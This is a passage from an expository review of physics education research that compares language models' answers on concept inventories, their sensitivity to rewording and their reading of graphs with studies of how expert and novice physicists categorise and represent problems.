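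### Why a model's errors gather on one distractor

When a model failed on the relativity inventory, it usually failed the same way each time, while the students' wrong answers were spread over several distractors. Tufino and colleagues measured this with Shannon entropy, which is zero if all responses fall on one option and grows as they spread out:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Here *p* is the share of responses for each option. GPT-5.2's answers about the drone have an entropy of 0, and its answers about the pendulum, which were 60% right and 40% "parabolic", have an entropy of 0.97. Five equally popular options would give 2.32. Over the 21 questions, each of the three models had lower entropy than the students, and chance would very rarely produce such a difference.

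This result is less informative than it looks, because entropy is also zero when every response is correct. A model that always gets 17 questions right will therefore seem more concentrated than a class of students, whatever its errors are like. The comparison is also between 267 students who each answered once and one model that answered 30 times. A student who had to answer the drone question 30 times would probably repeat her answer as well, so the model's 30 runs are more like one student's repeated answers than a class's. The students also took the test in Italian and the models in English. Tufino and colleagues treat the comparison with students as exploratory.

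A model's wrong answers may concentrate on one option, at least on questions with pictures, because the model misreads the drawing the same way each time and then applies correct physics to it. Students' wrong answers are more spread out because they make different mistakes. One student might misunderstand the viewpoint while another forgets that gravity cancels out in free fall, and each mistake leads to a different distractor.

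Which distractor a model picks is better evidence than how often it picks it. GPT-5.2 without reasoning got eleven questions wrong at least once. On four of them, its most common wrong answer was also the students', but it seldom missed those four. On the six it missed most often, its most common wrong answer never matched the students'. So GPT-5.2 missed those six for reasons the distractors weren't written to capture.

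One of the four overlaps does look like a student's mistake. The question asks what path an apple falling from a tree appears to follow when seen by a passenger in an accelerating train. In one run, GPT-5.2 explained why the path is a straight line, but then added that a projectile must follow a parabola and chose the parabola as its answer. In four runs, it chose the same wrong answer as 43% of the students.

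### "Comoving" and "attached"

The first question of the inventory has no difficult picture and asks about the acceleration of a body in a frame of reference fixed to that body. The answer is zero because the body never moves relative to that frame. The Italian original calls the frame *solidale al corpo*, roughly "fixed to the body", which the English translation at first rendered as "comoving". GPT-5.2 without reasoning answered the question correctly in one of 30 runs. The two Gemini models answered correctly every time, and 87% of the students who read the question in Italian got it right, according to the preprint by Tufino, Giovanzana and colleagues (2026).

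The physicists then changed "comoving" to "attached" and ran the question again. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 3% to 80%.

GPT-5.2's explanations show that it often took "comoving" to describe a frame that matches the body's velocity only at a single instant, which is how some texts on special relativity use the word. In such a frame the body is momentarily at rest but still accelerating, so zero would be the wrong answer. Most of the 29 errors therefore came from how GPT-5.2 understood a word, and are weak evidence of how it understands acceleration. The errors that remained with "attached" are more worrying because GPT-5.2 confused the physics, switching from the acceleration in the body's own frame to the acceleration someone on the ground would measure.

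The translation seems to explain only part of this. A physicist who knows both senses of "comoving" would probably notice that a first-year question about Galilean relativity uses the simpler one. Choosing the right sense from context is part of knowing a subject, and both Gemini models did so. The 73% average for GPT-5.2 counts the question in its easier wording. With the original wording, the average would be about 70%.

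### The toddler's toy trucks

West found a similar weakness in 2023, when he stopped using textbook language. He told GPT-4 that he had been racing toy vehicles off the dining table with his toddler, and that the big truck he kept pushing went much further before hitting the carpet than the little sedan his son pushed. He asked whether that was because the truck was so much bulkier.

It was not. A toy that leaves a level table at speed *v* from height *h* lands at a distance

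$$x = v\sqrt{\frac{2h}{g}}$$

from the edge, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. The mass doesn't appear, and the table is equally high for both toys, so the truck must have left the table faster. The story even suggests why, since a grown man was pushing the truck and a toddler was pushing the sedan.

GPT-4 replied that if both toys received about the same force, the heavier truck would have more momentum and therefore travel further. But momentum doesn't determine the distance, and given the same push, the heavier truck would leave the table more slowly and land nearer. GPT-4's assumption therefore leads to the opposite of the result it was meant to explain. Yet GPT-4 had correctly answered the FCI question that inspired this one, in which two balls of different weight roll off a table at the same speed.

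West admitted that his version is harder, because one has to reason backwards from the distances to an unstated difference in speed. He tried only three such informal questions, and other people got more sensible answers with different wording, so the evidence is anecdotal. Still, it suggests that the FCI's wording had helped GPT-4. The original question states that the speeds are equal and leaves out everything irrelevant. Someone had already turned a real event into a physics problem, and GPT-4 only had to solve it. West suspected that the weakness came from the training text and was not inherent to language models.

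A later test partly supports him. Dunlap, Parent and Widenhorn (2026), in *Feedback Indices to Evaluate LLM Responses to Rebuttals*, asked several OpenAI models how fast a basketball is going at the bottom of a wooden ramp one metre high. Nothing in the question mentions that the ball rolls or that it is hollow, and both facts matter, because some of the energy goes into the spin:

$$v = \sqrt{\frac{2gh}{1+k}}$$

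The number *k* is 0 for an object that slides without friction, 2/5 for a solid ball that rolls and 2/3 for a hollow one. These values give the three answer options: 4.4, 3.7 and 3.4 metres per second. GPT-4.1 usually treated the basketball as solid, and its two smaller versions usually treated it as sliding. GPT-5 treated it as hollow in one run out of 40 with almost no reasoning, and in all 40 with medium or high reasoning. However, the three options hint that there is a choice to make, and West's question gave no such hint.

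### Altered questions and newer models

Dunlap and colleagues also altered the FCI question about the ball on a string, giving it a new drawing and a different correct letter. All 17 combinations of model and reasoning setting gave some form of the answer that the ball flies off along a tangent, but many then picked a path in the drawing that isn't a tangent. GPT-5 scored highest, at 80%, and all its wrong answers at that setting were the same path. GPT-4 had answered this question correctly in words in 2023, so the principle wasn't the obstacle here either.

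Researchers outside physics have tested rewording more systematically. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, paraphrased factual and mathematical questions for 13 models without changing their meaning. Overall scores hardly changed, but many individual answers switched between right and wrong, in some cases on more than 23% of the questions. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) compares famous probability puzzles with disguised versions of them. Most models were close to perfect on the famous versions but lost over 20% on average on the disguised ones. The losses were largest among models that didn't reason step by step. Some stronger models recognised the original puzzle despite the disguise, so a model can still draw on memory when the wording is new.

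A model can also answer correctly while being somewhat sensitive to irrelevant details. Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026), in *Confidence Without Cause*, asked a small, older model for the kinetic energy of a moving object and mentioned the floor area of the laboratory. The model gave the right energy whether the floor was 10 or 80 square metres, but the probability it assigned to that answer fell by almost two thirds. The largest models may not behave the same way, since Mishra and colleagues found big differences even between two small ones.

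Recent models answer nearly all ordinary text-only questions correctly. Donaldson and colleagues gave models from late 2025 a set of 18 university problems, most of them calculations, and GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored between 97% and 100% in each subject. The models lost some of the few missing marks for not stating that light is an electromagnetic wave, which the marking scheme required. In *Assessing AI in Introductory Physics Problem Solving*, Bralin and Rebello (2026) found that even o4-mini, a cheaper OpenAI model from before GPT-5, solved 96% of the text-only problems they took from a standard textbook. Those problems had long been in print, so this result is weaker evidence of how models handle new questions than the results on the relativity inventory.

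The models of late 2026 do about as well on much harder material. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 98.7% on the quantum field theory problems in *LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics, yet Gaps Remain* (2026). Conceptual errors were uncommon among the strongest models, but they still sometimes gave a familiar textbook result instead of the one the question asked for. Ansari and colleagues saw something similar when they examined 45 questions that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol kept missing. One question, about the interference of sodium light, explicitly excludes a certain wavelength. GPT-5.6 Sol used that wavelength in all four attempts, though the rest of its solution was correct.

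These slips resemble GPT-5.2's trouble with "comoving". In each case the model could do the physics but answered a more familiar question than the one asked. Such slips are now rare, and Ansari and colleagues had to look among the hardest problems to find them.

### Familiar physics in new wording

For the models Tufino and colleagues tested, the relativity inventory convincingly rules out stored answers. It also makes close matching to known questions unlikely, but the evidence for this is weaker because physicists have long written about trains, boats and falling lifts. Tufino and colleagues describe their test as one of new formulations of familiar physics, and they accept that practice on similar problems may have contributed to the high scores.

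In one example from *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026), a problem asks for the shape of a hanging elastic rope whose natural length is zero, which the solver is supposed to derive from the law of elasticity. One model got stuck on the derivation, then wrote that it recalled the shape was a parabola and added "I've seen this." The answer was correct and got full marks. A physicist might also rely on memory in an exam, but the answer is not evidence that the model could have derived the shape.

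Researchers can further reduce the role of memory by changing the physics itself. Zhang (2026), in *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, described invented worlds in everyday language to Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model had to work out the rules from ten or twelve observations, restate them precisely and then predict outcomes in new situations. In the easiest world, a steady push produces a steady speed, and an object stops the moment the push ends. This is close to what many students believe before they take physics.

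The models passed 6 of 15 runs in that world, 6 of 15 in a world built on Aristotle's mechanics and none of 15 in the hardest one. The scoring is strict, because one failed step fails the whole run. In the first world, GPT-5.5 got the physics right in all five of its runs but failed three of them for listing its rules in a disorganised way. On the physics alone, the models passed 9 of the 15 runs in that world. Gemini 3.1 Pro accounted for most of the remaining failures, because it brought Newton's second law back in during four of its five runs.

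In the hardest world, everything one can measure about a closed system shrinks by 1% per second: the swing of a pendulum, the temperature of a sealed cup, the spin of a top. Of 60 numerical predictions, none had the direction of change wrong, but 23 had the wrong amount. Usually the model had assumed that energy was what decayed and had calculated the rest from that. For a weight on a spring, energy goes as the square of the amplitude, so the two assumptions give different results. After 100 seconds, a swing of 10 centimetres should have shrunk to

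$$10 \times 0.99^{100} \approx 3.7 \text{ cm}$$

but if the energy loses 1% per second instead, the swing is still

$$10 \times \sqrt{0.99^{100}} \approx 6.1 \text{ cm}$$

The observations never mention energy, and one of them gives the figure of 3.7 centimetres. The models had the right general idea about the new world but used real physics to calculate part of it. Many physicists would probably be tempted to do the same, and without their scores on the same task it is hard to say how much models differ from people here. But a test that uses only real physics can't reveal this mistake, because the familiar relation is correct in that setting.

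## Recognising the principle behind a problem

In the hardest of Zhang's invented worlds, the models usually started from energy when a simpler starting point would have fit the observations. Choosing where to start is a separate skill, and psychologists have long used it to tell experts from novices in physics. In their usual test, a researcher gives someone a stack of problems and asks which ones belong together, without asking them to solve any.

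### Sorting problems into piles

Chi, Feltovich and Glaser (1981), in *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices*, asked eight undergraduates and eight advanced doctoral students in physics to sort 24 textbook problems by how similarly they would solve them. The undergraduates had just finished a semester of mechanics, and the doctoral students counted as experts. Each problem was typed on a card without a diagram. Participants had no pencil or paper, so they couldn't work the problems out first.

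Novices and experts both made between eight and nine piles on average, and both nearly reproduced their own piles when they sorted the cards again, but they grouped the problems differently. Seven of the eight novices put a problem about a block sliding up a rough ramp with another about a block on a ramp. Six of the eight experts put it with a problem in which a spring shoots a block across a table until friction stops it. The two problems the experts paired look nothing alike, but one can solve both by working out how much energy the block starts with and where that energy goes. When asked for their reasons, novices mentioned inclined planes and experts mentioned conservation of energy.

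The experts also took longer the first time, about 45 seconds per problem compared with 30 for the novices. Chi and colleagues thought this made sense if the experts had to look beyond the scene described in the problem to find the principle.

### Two problems that differ only in the question

In a follow-up, Chi and colleagues put together 20 problems that combined the same objects with different principles. Two of them are identical except for the last sentence. In both, a man of mass *M*₁ holds a rope that runs over a frictionless pulley to a lighter block of mass *M*₂, and he sinks to the ground from a height *X*. The solver has to find the tension in the rope in one problem and the man's speed when he lands in the other.

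The tension is a force, so one has to look at the forces on each body separately. Gravity pulls each of them down, the rope pulls each of them up, and both have the same acceleration *a* in opposite directions. Newton's second law gives

$$M_1 g - T = M_1 a, \qquad T - M_2 g = M_2 a \quad\Rightarrow\quad T = \frac{2M_1M_2}{M_1+M_2}\,g$$

For the speed, one can ignore the rope. The man loses height *X*, the block gains it, and the difference in gravitational energy goes into the motion of both. If he starts from rest,

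$$M_1 gX - M_2 gX = \tfrac{1}{2}(M_1+M_2)v^2 \quad\Rightarrow\quad v = \sqrt{\frac{2gX(M_1-M_2)}{M_1+M_2}}$$

If an 80-kilogram man hangs from one end of a rope over a pulley and a 60-kilogram block hangs from the other, the tension in the rope would be 672 newtons, and the man would land at 3.7 metres per second after falling 5 metres.

Chi and colleagues report how four people at different levels sorted this set. The novice put four problems in one pile because each had a block hanging down, although two were about forces and two about energy. He also labelled two problems "conservation of energy" because their wording mentions energy, although their solutions depend mainly on momentum. A fourth-year physics student sorted by principle but then subdivided by object, making a separate pile for force problems that involve springs. A professor's piles matched the intended principles for all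 but one problem. These results illustrate how the skill might develop, but one person per level is too few to establish it.

The intended principle isn't always the only correct one. The man's acceleration is *g*(*M*₁ − *M*₂)/(*M*₁ + *M*₂), and putting that into *v*² = 2*aX* gives the same speed without using energy. A physicist who thinks this way has a good reason to group the two pulley problems together, as a novice would, so we can learn little from the grouping without knowing the sorter's reason for it. Chi and colleagues knew that some problems had two solutions, and they classified each problem by whichever solution seemed simplest or most elegant. *Assessing Expertise in Introductory Physics Using Categorization Task* (Mason and Singh, 2011) reports that physics professors disagreed when asked whether elegance should count, and many thought any correct method was expert enough.

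### What an expert reads into the words

To learn how experts find the principle, which the piles alone don't show, Chi and colleagues asked two physicists who taught mechanics and two students with an A in the subject to think aloud about how they would approach the same 20 problems. One physicist named a possible principle after reading only a fifth of the problem on average.

In one problem, a block is dropped from a height *X* onto a spring. The word "dropped" and the height suggested conservation of energy to this physicist. She then read on to check that it would work, looking for a definite start and end and for anything, such as friction, that would remove energy. The end was the point of maximum compression, which the question was about.

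A student who read the same problem thought of one formula for gravity, *F* = *Mg*, and one for springs, *F* = *kx*, and set the two forces equal. That gives a compression of *Mg*/*k*. But this is only the point where the forces balance, and the block is moving at its fastest there. If *X* is the height above the relaxed spring, energy conservation gives the real maximum:

$$Mg(X+x) = \tfrac{1}{2}kx^2 \quad\Rightarrow\quad x = \frac{Mg}{k}\left(1+\sqrt{1+\frac{2kX}{Mg}}\right)$$

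This is at least twice the student's value, however small the drop. Both of the student's formulas are correct, and neither answers the question.

Experts seem to notice the same words in a physics problem as novices do, but infer more from them. When eight novices and eight experts, all graduate students, circled the words that helped them judge how hard each problem was, novices had also circled almost all of the experts' words. The experts cited features the text never stated, such as "no external forces" or a clear before and after, while the novices cited friction, pulleys and springs. Chi and colleagues concluded that experts store their knowledge around principles, along with the conditions under which each one applies, while novices store theirs around kinds of objects.

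### Larger groups and different problems

More than 3,000 later works cite the 1981 study, but its main experiment had 16 participants. Mason and Singh repeated the experiment on paper with 403 students from three introductory courses, 21 graduate students and seven professors. Each person grouped 25 problems. Mason and Singh could identify only seven of the original 24 problems, so they gave those to one class and wrote or adapted the rest.

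The researchers counted a category as good if it was based on the underlying principle, and checked this standard with three professors. On average, students in a calculus-based course put 34% of the problems in good categories, compared with 19% for students in an algebra-based course. The calculus group's results overlapped heavily with the graduate students'. The gap between the professors and the graduate students was larger than the gap between the graduate students and the calculus group, which suggests that the graduate students treated as experts in 1981 had only intermediate expertise.

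The share of people who used some of the categories also differed between the studies:

| Category | 1981 novices (8) | 1981 experts (8) | Calculus-based students (180) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inclined planes | 50% | – | 18% |
| Springs | 75% | 25% | 30% |
| Momentum principles | 25% | 75% | 64% |
| Newton's second law | – | 75% | 38% |
| Energy principles | – | 75% | 73% |

Mason and Singh find it hard to explain why no novice in 1981 used Newton's second law or energy principles as a category. This may be partly because Chi and colleagues listed only categories that more than one person in a group had used, so a category used by just one of the eight people in a group would appear as a dash in the table. The two sets of problems also differed. Even so, of the students in algebra-based physics who sorted the seven original problems, 31% used an energy category for them and only 19% used an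 inclined-plane category.

Interviews showed that a poor choice of category doesn't always reflect a lack of knowledge. One student had filed a problem under "friction" because so many problems involve forces that "force" seemed too vague. Professors, by contrast, occasionally named a principle that wouldn't solve the problem, and some corrected themselves when asked how they would solve it.

Wolf, Dougherty and Kortemeyer (2012), in *An empirical approach to interpreting card-sorting data*, took a different approach and didn't grade the piles at all. They had 18 professors and 23 novices sort 50 problems, then measured how far apart any two people's sortings were. If *X*ᵢⱼ is the number of piles in which one person put problems *i* and *j* together, and *Y*ᵢⱼ is the same number for another person, the distance is

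$$d = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\left|X_{ij}-Y_{ij}\right|$$

Suppose one person groups problems 1, 2 and 3 together and leaves 4 alone, and another pairs 1 with 2 and 3 with 4. Turning the first arrangement into the second requires breaking two pairs (1 and 3, 2 and 3) and making one (3 and 4), so the distance is 3.

Wolf and colleagues then looked for the main ways in which all 41 people differed. The biggest difference, which had nothing to do with physics, was between "stackers", who make a few large piles and often put a problem in several of them, and "spreaders", who make many small ones. The difference between experts and novices came second. They suggest that card sorting may reveal more about how people organise things than about their physics.

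The choice of problems also strongly affects the results. Wolf and colleagues describe earlier work by Henry Veldhuis, who tested 94 introductory students, five intermediate students and 20 professors with four sets of problems. He could draw no conclusion from the set that imitated the original or from a similar selection of textbook problems. Professors clearly sorted by principle only in the other two sets, where he had designed every problem to combine one principle with one kind of object. *Differentiating expert and novice cognitive structures*, by Wolf, Dougherty and Kortemeyer, also attributes frequent failures to repeat the 1981 result to the problems used.

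The original finding therefore holds in a weaker form. On average, and with suitable problems, physics professors group problems by principle more than beginners do. How one person sorts one set of problems is poor evidence of how that person's knowledge is organised.

### Intuitions that remain after training

In *Toward an epistemology of physics* (1993), the physicist and education researcher Andrea diSessa argued that beginners have a large collection of small intuitions and no real theory of motion, not even a wrong one. He called these intuitions phenomenological primitives, and his approach is known as "knowledge in pieces". Two examples are that more effort produces more result and that motion dies away by itself. Each intuition feels too obvious to need explaining, and the situation determines which ones come to mind. This account differs from what the 1981 study might suggest, which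 is that experts have replaced a bad way of classifying problems with a good one.

In diSessa's view, learning physics reorganises these pieces without deleting them. Someone who believes that more effort produces more result may wrongly expect a steady push to produce a steady speed. A physicist can apply the same intuition to acceleration, which does increase with a harder push. Learning physics has changed where she uses the intuition and how far she trusts it.

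If people assemble their answers from such pieces on the spot, the same person might sort the same problems differently on another day. Wolf and colleagues consider this a reasonable view of card sorting. The stable second sort in 1981 is weak evidence against this view, because it came soon after the first and people could have remembered their piles.

Some evidence suggests that naive ideas persist even in people with a doctorate in physics. In *An fMRI study of scientists with a Ph.D. in physics*, Allaire-Duquette, Brault Foisy and colleagues (2021) scanned the brains of 25 physicists as they judged whether ideas were scientifically correct. The physicists were slower and less accurate on naive ideas than on comparable control ideas, and a network of regions at the front of the brain was more active. Earlier studies of students had linked such regions to inhibitory control, the ability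 to hold back a tempting response. *A Systematic Review of MRI Neuroimaging for Education Research* describes a similar result by Masson and colleagues. When students saw electric circuits that matched a common misconception, the more expert students had more activity in regions associated with inhibition.

The response times fit the idea that a physicist still has to suppress the naive answer. The brain scans add less support than they seem to, because the same frontal regions also tend to be active when a task is hard for other reasons. We can't tell from either result whether the old intuition is just an obstacle or, as diSessa would expect, is still useful in other situations.

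Surface features still influence experts. In *The relation between problem categorization and problem solving among experts and novices*, Hardiman, Dufresne and Mestre asked people whether two mechanics problems would have similar solutions. Experts relied mainly on the underlying principle, but they did worse when superficial similarities interfered.

### GPT-5 Thinking on the tests for experts

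Kortemeyer (2025), in *The Boiling-Frog Problem of Physics Education*, tried several of these ideas on GPT-5 Thinking, an OpenAI reasoning model. He began with a problem in which beginners are tempted to put numbers into formulas too early. A 60-kilogram woman stands on a scale in an elevator. The elevator and scale together have a mass of 815 kilograms, and the cable pulls upward with a force of 9,410 newtons. The problem asks what the scale reads, what it would read on the Moon with the same pull from the cable if gravity there were a fifth as strong, and what it would read on Earth for a 12-kilogram toddler.

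If the person has mass *m* and everything hanging from the cable has total mass *M*, the acceleration is *T*/*M* − *g*. The scale has to support the person against gravity and also accelerate them upward:

$$N = m(g+a) = m\left(g+\frac{T}{M}-g\right) = \frac{m}{M}\,T$$

Gravity cancels, so the scale reads 645 newtons for the woman on both Earth and the Moon. A beginner may miss this and calculate the Moon reading from scratch. The toddler's reading is 137 newtons, because the elevator is lighter with the toddler in it than with the woman and accelerates faster. A beginner may assume that it is a fifth of the woman's (129 newtons).

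GPT-5 Thinking avoided both traps. It worked with symbols, noted that gravity cancels, and checked the result, as a good physicist would. However, Kortemeyer had used the problem in an article about a decade earlier, so the model's training data may have included it.

He then gave the model 60 multiple-choice questions from the final exams of his 2008–09 introductory courses and asked it to sort them by how similar their solutions were. It produced 18 categories, including "Forces & Newton's laws", "Circuits" and "Optics". Kortemeyer judges these categories relevant to the solutions and more than surface features, and concludes that the result is "not novice-like".

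That conclusion is fair but limited, because most of the categories read like chapter titles. "Optics" includes polarisation, lenses and the resolution of images, which students learn to calculate in different ways. "Modern/relativistic/nuclear" includes both the photoelectric effect and radioactive decay. Students can find an electron's energy in the photoelectric effect by adding up energies, much as with the block on the ramp, but decay problems usually involve an exponential law. A program could also assign many such questions to the right chapter from their vocabulary, since a question that mentions a lens is nearly always about optics. The pulley problems are harder to sort because their vocabulary differs only in the last sentence.

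Kortemeyer also didn't have any students or physicists sort the same 60 questions, so nobody can say whether these categories are closer to a professor's or a good first-year student's. He mentions that card-sorting results are notoriously difficult to replicate, and he is one of the researchers who showed how much they depend on the problems. The procedure differs too, because Chi's sorters couldn't write anything down, while a reasoning model can work on the problems before it sorts them.

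The exam scores are stronger evidence. GPT-5 Thinking got 27 of 30 questions right on the first exam and 25 of 30 on the second. Most of its mistakes involved reading circuit diagrams or drawing light rays with a ruler. Kortemeyer randomised the questions and didn't take them from a textbook, so the model is unlikely to have seen them in that form. It must have found a suitable principle, or at least a method that worked, for most of them.

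Kortemeyer also had the model fill in the Colorado Learning Attitudes about Science Survey five times. The survey covers what people think about physics and how one learns it, and answers count as favourable if they match experts' answers. The model's answers were all favourable each time. Kortemeyer points out that the survey was designed for humans and that the model was only simulating an attitude. A student who knows what the teacher wants to hear could also give favourable answers, so this result shows almost nothing about how the model approaches a problem.

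### Asking a model to answer like a beginner

An experienced teacher can often predict which wrong answer a beginner will choose. In 2023, West tested whether ChatGPT could do the same, which would help instructors prepare lessons. He told it to answer 23 FCI questions as a high-school student who had never studied physics.

He scored the answers on the 13 questions for which his own students' most popular answer before the course was wrong. An answer earned more points the more students had chosen it, and a score of 100 meant that the model had picked the most popular answer every time. Random guessing would score about 58. GPT-3.5 scored 63, and GPT-4, which was much better at physics, scored only 36.

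GPT-4 kept giving the correct answers to questions that few beginners get right. It avoided naming Newton's laws but presented their consequences as common sense, writing for instance that it "makes sense" for the forces on a steadily moving object to balance. West compared both models to a professor who can hardly remember not knowing the subject. When Kortemeyer asked GPT-5 Thinking to act like an undergraduate two years later, its tone became more casual but its method barely changed.

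GPT-4 imitates students' mistakes better when told which misconception to hold than when told only what kind of student to be. In *Educational data augmentation in physics education research using ChatGPT*, it averaged about 24 out of 30 on the Force Concept Inventory whether it was told to answer as a tenth-grader or as an engineering student, and about 25 with no role. When told to hold a particular misconception, it usually scored much lower. Given the impetus idea, for example, it answered that a ball swung on a string would follow a curve after the string broke, as a student with that belief would.

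But the imitation was odd in two ways. First, GPT-4 described what "a person might choose" and then gave the correct answer and the reason for it. Second, when the researchers told it to believe that the stronger party in an interaction exerts the greater force, it got almost every question on the test wrong. A real student with this belief would miss the question about the truck and the car, but might still know that two balls of different weight land at the same time. The model applied the mistaken idea, or something like it, far too widely. In diSessa's terms, it didn't reproduce how a student's ideas depend on the situation.

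These failures show that GPT-4 could describe misconceptions more easily than it could use them to imitate a beginner. They also make it unlikely that the model answered ordinary physics questions by starting from a beginner's intuition and correcting it, as the physicists in the scanner may have done. They don't show that GPT-4 lacked understanding of physics, since plenty of good physicists are bad at imitating beginners.

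### Expert answers without expert organisation

Chi and colleagues had a good explanation for why people would organise physics by principle. Someone solving a problem can't try every formula she knows without running out of time or losing track, but recognising the type of problem leaves her only a few sensible options.

A reasoning model has less need to choose the right principle first, because it can try energy conservation on the pulley problem, find that this doesn't give the tension, and start again with forces, all in a few seconds. Its final answer would look just like that of a physicist who saw the right approach at once. A correct solution is therefore weaker evidence of expert organisation in a model than in a person, even when it is equally good evidence of the ability to solve the problem.

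Training could still lead a model to group problems by principle, because one method would then cover many cases. The exam results and the symbolic solution to the elevator problem are compatible with this, but also with a model that has learned hundreds of narrower types of problem and is good at checking its work.

Better tests are fairly easy to design. Researchers could turn off a model's intermediate reasoning and give it and a group of physicists the same problems, built like Veldhuis's so that the objects in a problem don't indicate which principle it needs. They could show the model only the first fifth of a problem and ask which principles might apply. Or they could add friction to the pulley and see whether the model still uses the simple energy equation. A model that consistently stopped using a principle when its conditions no longer held would have the part of expert organisation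 that matters most for solving problems, whether or not it stored its knowledge like a physicist.

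## Moving between words, graphs, diagrams and equations

The people who sorted problem cards for Chi and colleagues had no pencil or paper, but physicists usually draw something soon after they read a problem, then go back and forth between the drawing, the text and their equations. Each of these representations makes some facts about a situation easy to see and leaves others out.

### One braking car in four forms

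A 1,000-kilogram car is travelling along a level road at 20 metres per second. The driver brakes evenly, and the car stops after 4 seconds. These two sentences are one representation of the event. They give the order of events and mention the driver and the brakes, but a reader has to work out how far the car goes.

On a graph of velocity against time, the same motion is a straight line that starts at 20 metres per second and falls to zero at 4 seconds. Its slope is the acceleration, −20 ÷ 4 = −5 metres per second squared. The distance travelled is the area of the triangle under the line, ½ × 4 × 20 = 40 metres.

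A force diagram has an arrow for each force on the car at one moment. Gravity pulls the car down with 9,800 newtons, the road pushes it up with another 9,800, and friction pushes it backwards with 1,000 × 5 = 5,000 newtons, ignoring air resistance. No arrow points forwards, although the car is moving that way. A student who believes in impetus may well add a forward arrow, and a teacher would spot that mistake in the force diagram but not in a graph of the motion.

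The equations for the car's velocity and position are

$$v = 20 - 5t, \qquad x = 20t - 2.5t^2$$

Equations are best for trying out other numbers. The stopping distance is the square of the starting speed divided by twice the deceleration, so a car that starts at 40 metres per second needs 1,600 ÷ 10 = 160 metres, four times as far. But the equations give answers even for times after the car has stopped. At 6 seconds, they give a velocity of −10 metres per second and a position of 30 metres, as if the car had reversed. Comparing them with the original two sentences shows that the equations apply only up to 4 seconds, because brakes don't push a stationary car backwards.

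### How experts and beginners use them

For his doctoral thesis at the University of Colorado, *Towards an Understanding of How Students Use Representations in Physics Problem Solving*, Kohl (2007) watched people do this kind of work. He interviewed five physics graduate students as experts and twelve students from introductory courses as novices.

Six of the novices and all the experts had to group position graphs, velocity graphs, short animations and written descriptions of a moving car by the motion they showed. In one animation, a car enters from the left, slows down, reverses and leaves again. The matching velocity graph is a straight line that starts above zero and ends below it, while the position graph rises, levels off and comes back down. The other six novices and all the experts solved problems about forces between electric charges.

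The novices used about as many kinds of representation as the experts, and both groups began nearly every problem about charges with a picture. The groups differed in speed, in flexibility and in what they used each representation for.

| Average per person | Experts | Novices |
|---|---|---|
| Correct groups in the car task | 7.6 | 5.0 |
| Wrong groups in the car task | 0 | 1.0 |
| Minutes to group the six animations | 5.8 | 14.6 |
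| Minutes on the hardest charge problem | 4.7 | 10.4 |
| Switches between representations on that problem | 11.8 | 15.8 |
| Switches per minute on that problem | 2.4 | 1.5 |

Experts switched more often per minute but less often in total, because they finished sooner. They also relied less on one starting point. In the car task, three of the six novices began every group with an animation, and only one of the six tried to make a group without an animation. Every expert made at least one group without an animation, starting from a graph.

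Kohl also classified what people were doing in each ten-second stretch of the hardest charge problem. He counted drawing a picture as routine work, not analysis, if someone did it only because "that's what you do" and never looked at the picture again. The experts did more careful analysis and checking, and less work without a plan.

The study is small, and most of its experts were in their first or second year of graduate school. Most of the tasks were also easy for them, which could explain some of their speed. Kohl also gave them a harder puzzle, which two of the five got wrong. On that puzzle the experts switched 17 times on average, slightly more than the novices did on their hardest problem. Frequent switching therefore seems to be a sign that the solver finds the problem difficult, not that the solver is a beginner.

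### Why the answer doesn't reveal the skill

The puzzle that two experts failed to solve was presented entirely in words. A rope runs over pulley A, with a weight *W*₁ on its left end and a weight *W*₂ on its right. Pulley A hangs from the left end of a second rope, which goes over pulley B on the ceiling, down under pulley C and up to the ceiling again. Pulley C is attached to *W*₂. The solver has to find the ratio of the two weights.

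Hardly anyone can do this without a sketch. With one, it takes a few lines, provided that nothing moves and the ropes and pulleys weigh nothing. The first rope pulls with a force *W*₁ at both ends. Both sides of it pull pulley A down, so the second rope carries 2*W*₁. Two stretches of the second rope hold up pulley C, which gives 4*W*₁, and the first rope pulls up on *W*₂ directly with another *W*₁:

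$$W_2 = 4W_1 + W_1 = 5W_1$$

Someone who writes down "1 to 5" may have drawn a careful force diagram, imagined the ropes or copied the answer, and the answer sheet doesn't show which. Counting drawings wouldn't help much either. In a larger group of students that Kohl studied, those who drew a partly correct force diagram for a hard problem did no better than those who drew none.

This skill is even harder to observe in a language model. The model may write that it is picturing the ropes, but nobody can watch it go back and forth between a sketch and an equation. Researchers have mostly run simpler tests of whether a model can read the pictures that physicists use and whether its answer stays the same when the form of the problem changes.

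### From screenshots to near-perfect graph reading

Two years after West had to describe the figures of the Force Concept Inventory in words, *Multilingual Performance of a Multimodal Artificial Intelligence System* (Kortemeyer, Babayeva and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that accepts images, on screenshots. The 3,662 images covered physics inventories in 35 languages. In every subject except laboratory skills, GPT-4o scored higher than the average undergraduate who had finished a course, although the student averages were limited to those the researchers could find in the literature.

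GPT-4o did worse on questions that required it to interpret a picture than on text-only questions. Questions that were hard for it in one language also tended to be hard in the others, so the wording was probably not the main obstacle. But questions with pictures may also involve harder physics, and comparing different questions can't establish whether the pictures or the physics caused the difference.

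For *Multimodal large language models and physics visual tasks*, Polverini and Gregorcic (2025) chose four inventories, on motion graphs, electricity and magnetism, optics, and quantum mechanics, in which 100 of the 102 questions depend on an image. They asked 15 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each question ten times. The best model answered about 76% correctly and the worst 21%, and the more expensive models weren't always better.

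Scores rose quickly after that. In September 2025, Kortemeyer reported that GPT-5 Thinking answered 24 of 26 questions correctly on the Test of Understanding Graphs in Kinematics, the motion-graph inventory among those four. Both questions it missed require matching a graph to a second graph that shows its integral, the running total of the area under the first. For the braking car, this means matching the falling velocity line to a position curve that rises steeply at first and levels off at 40 metres.

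These two errors may reflect a failure to connect one graph with another, since GPT-5 Thinking read many other graphs correctly, but two questions from one attempt are weak evidence for that. Misreading a single curve among the answer options would have led to the same result. The inventory also dates from 1994, so the model's training data could include it.

### The same problem in four versions

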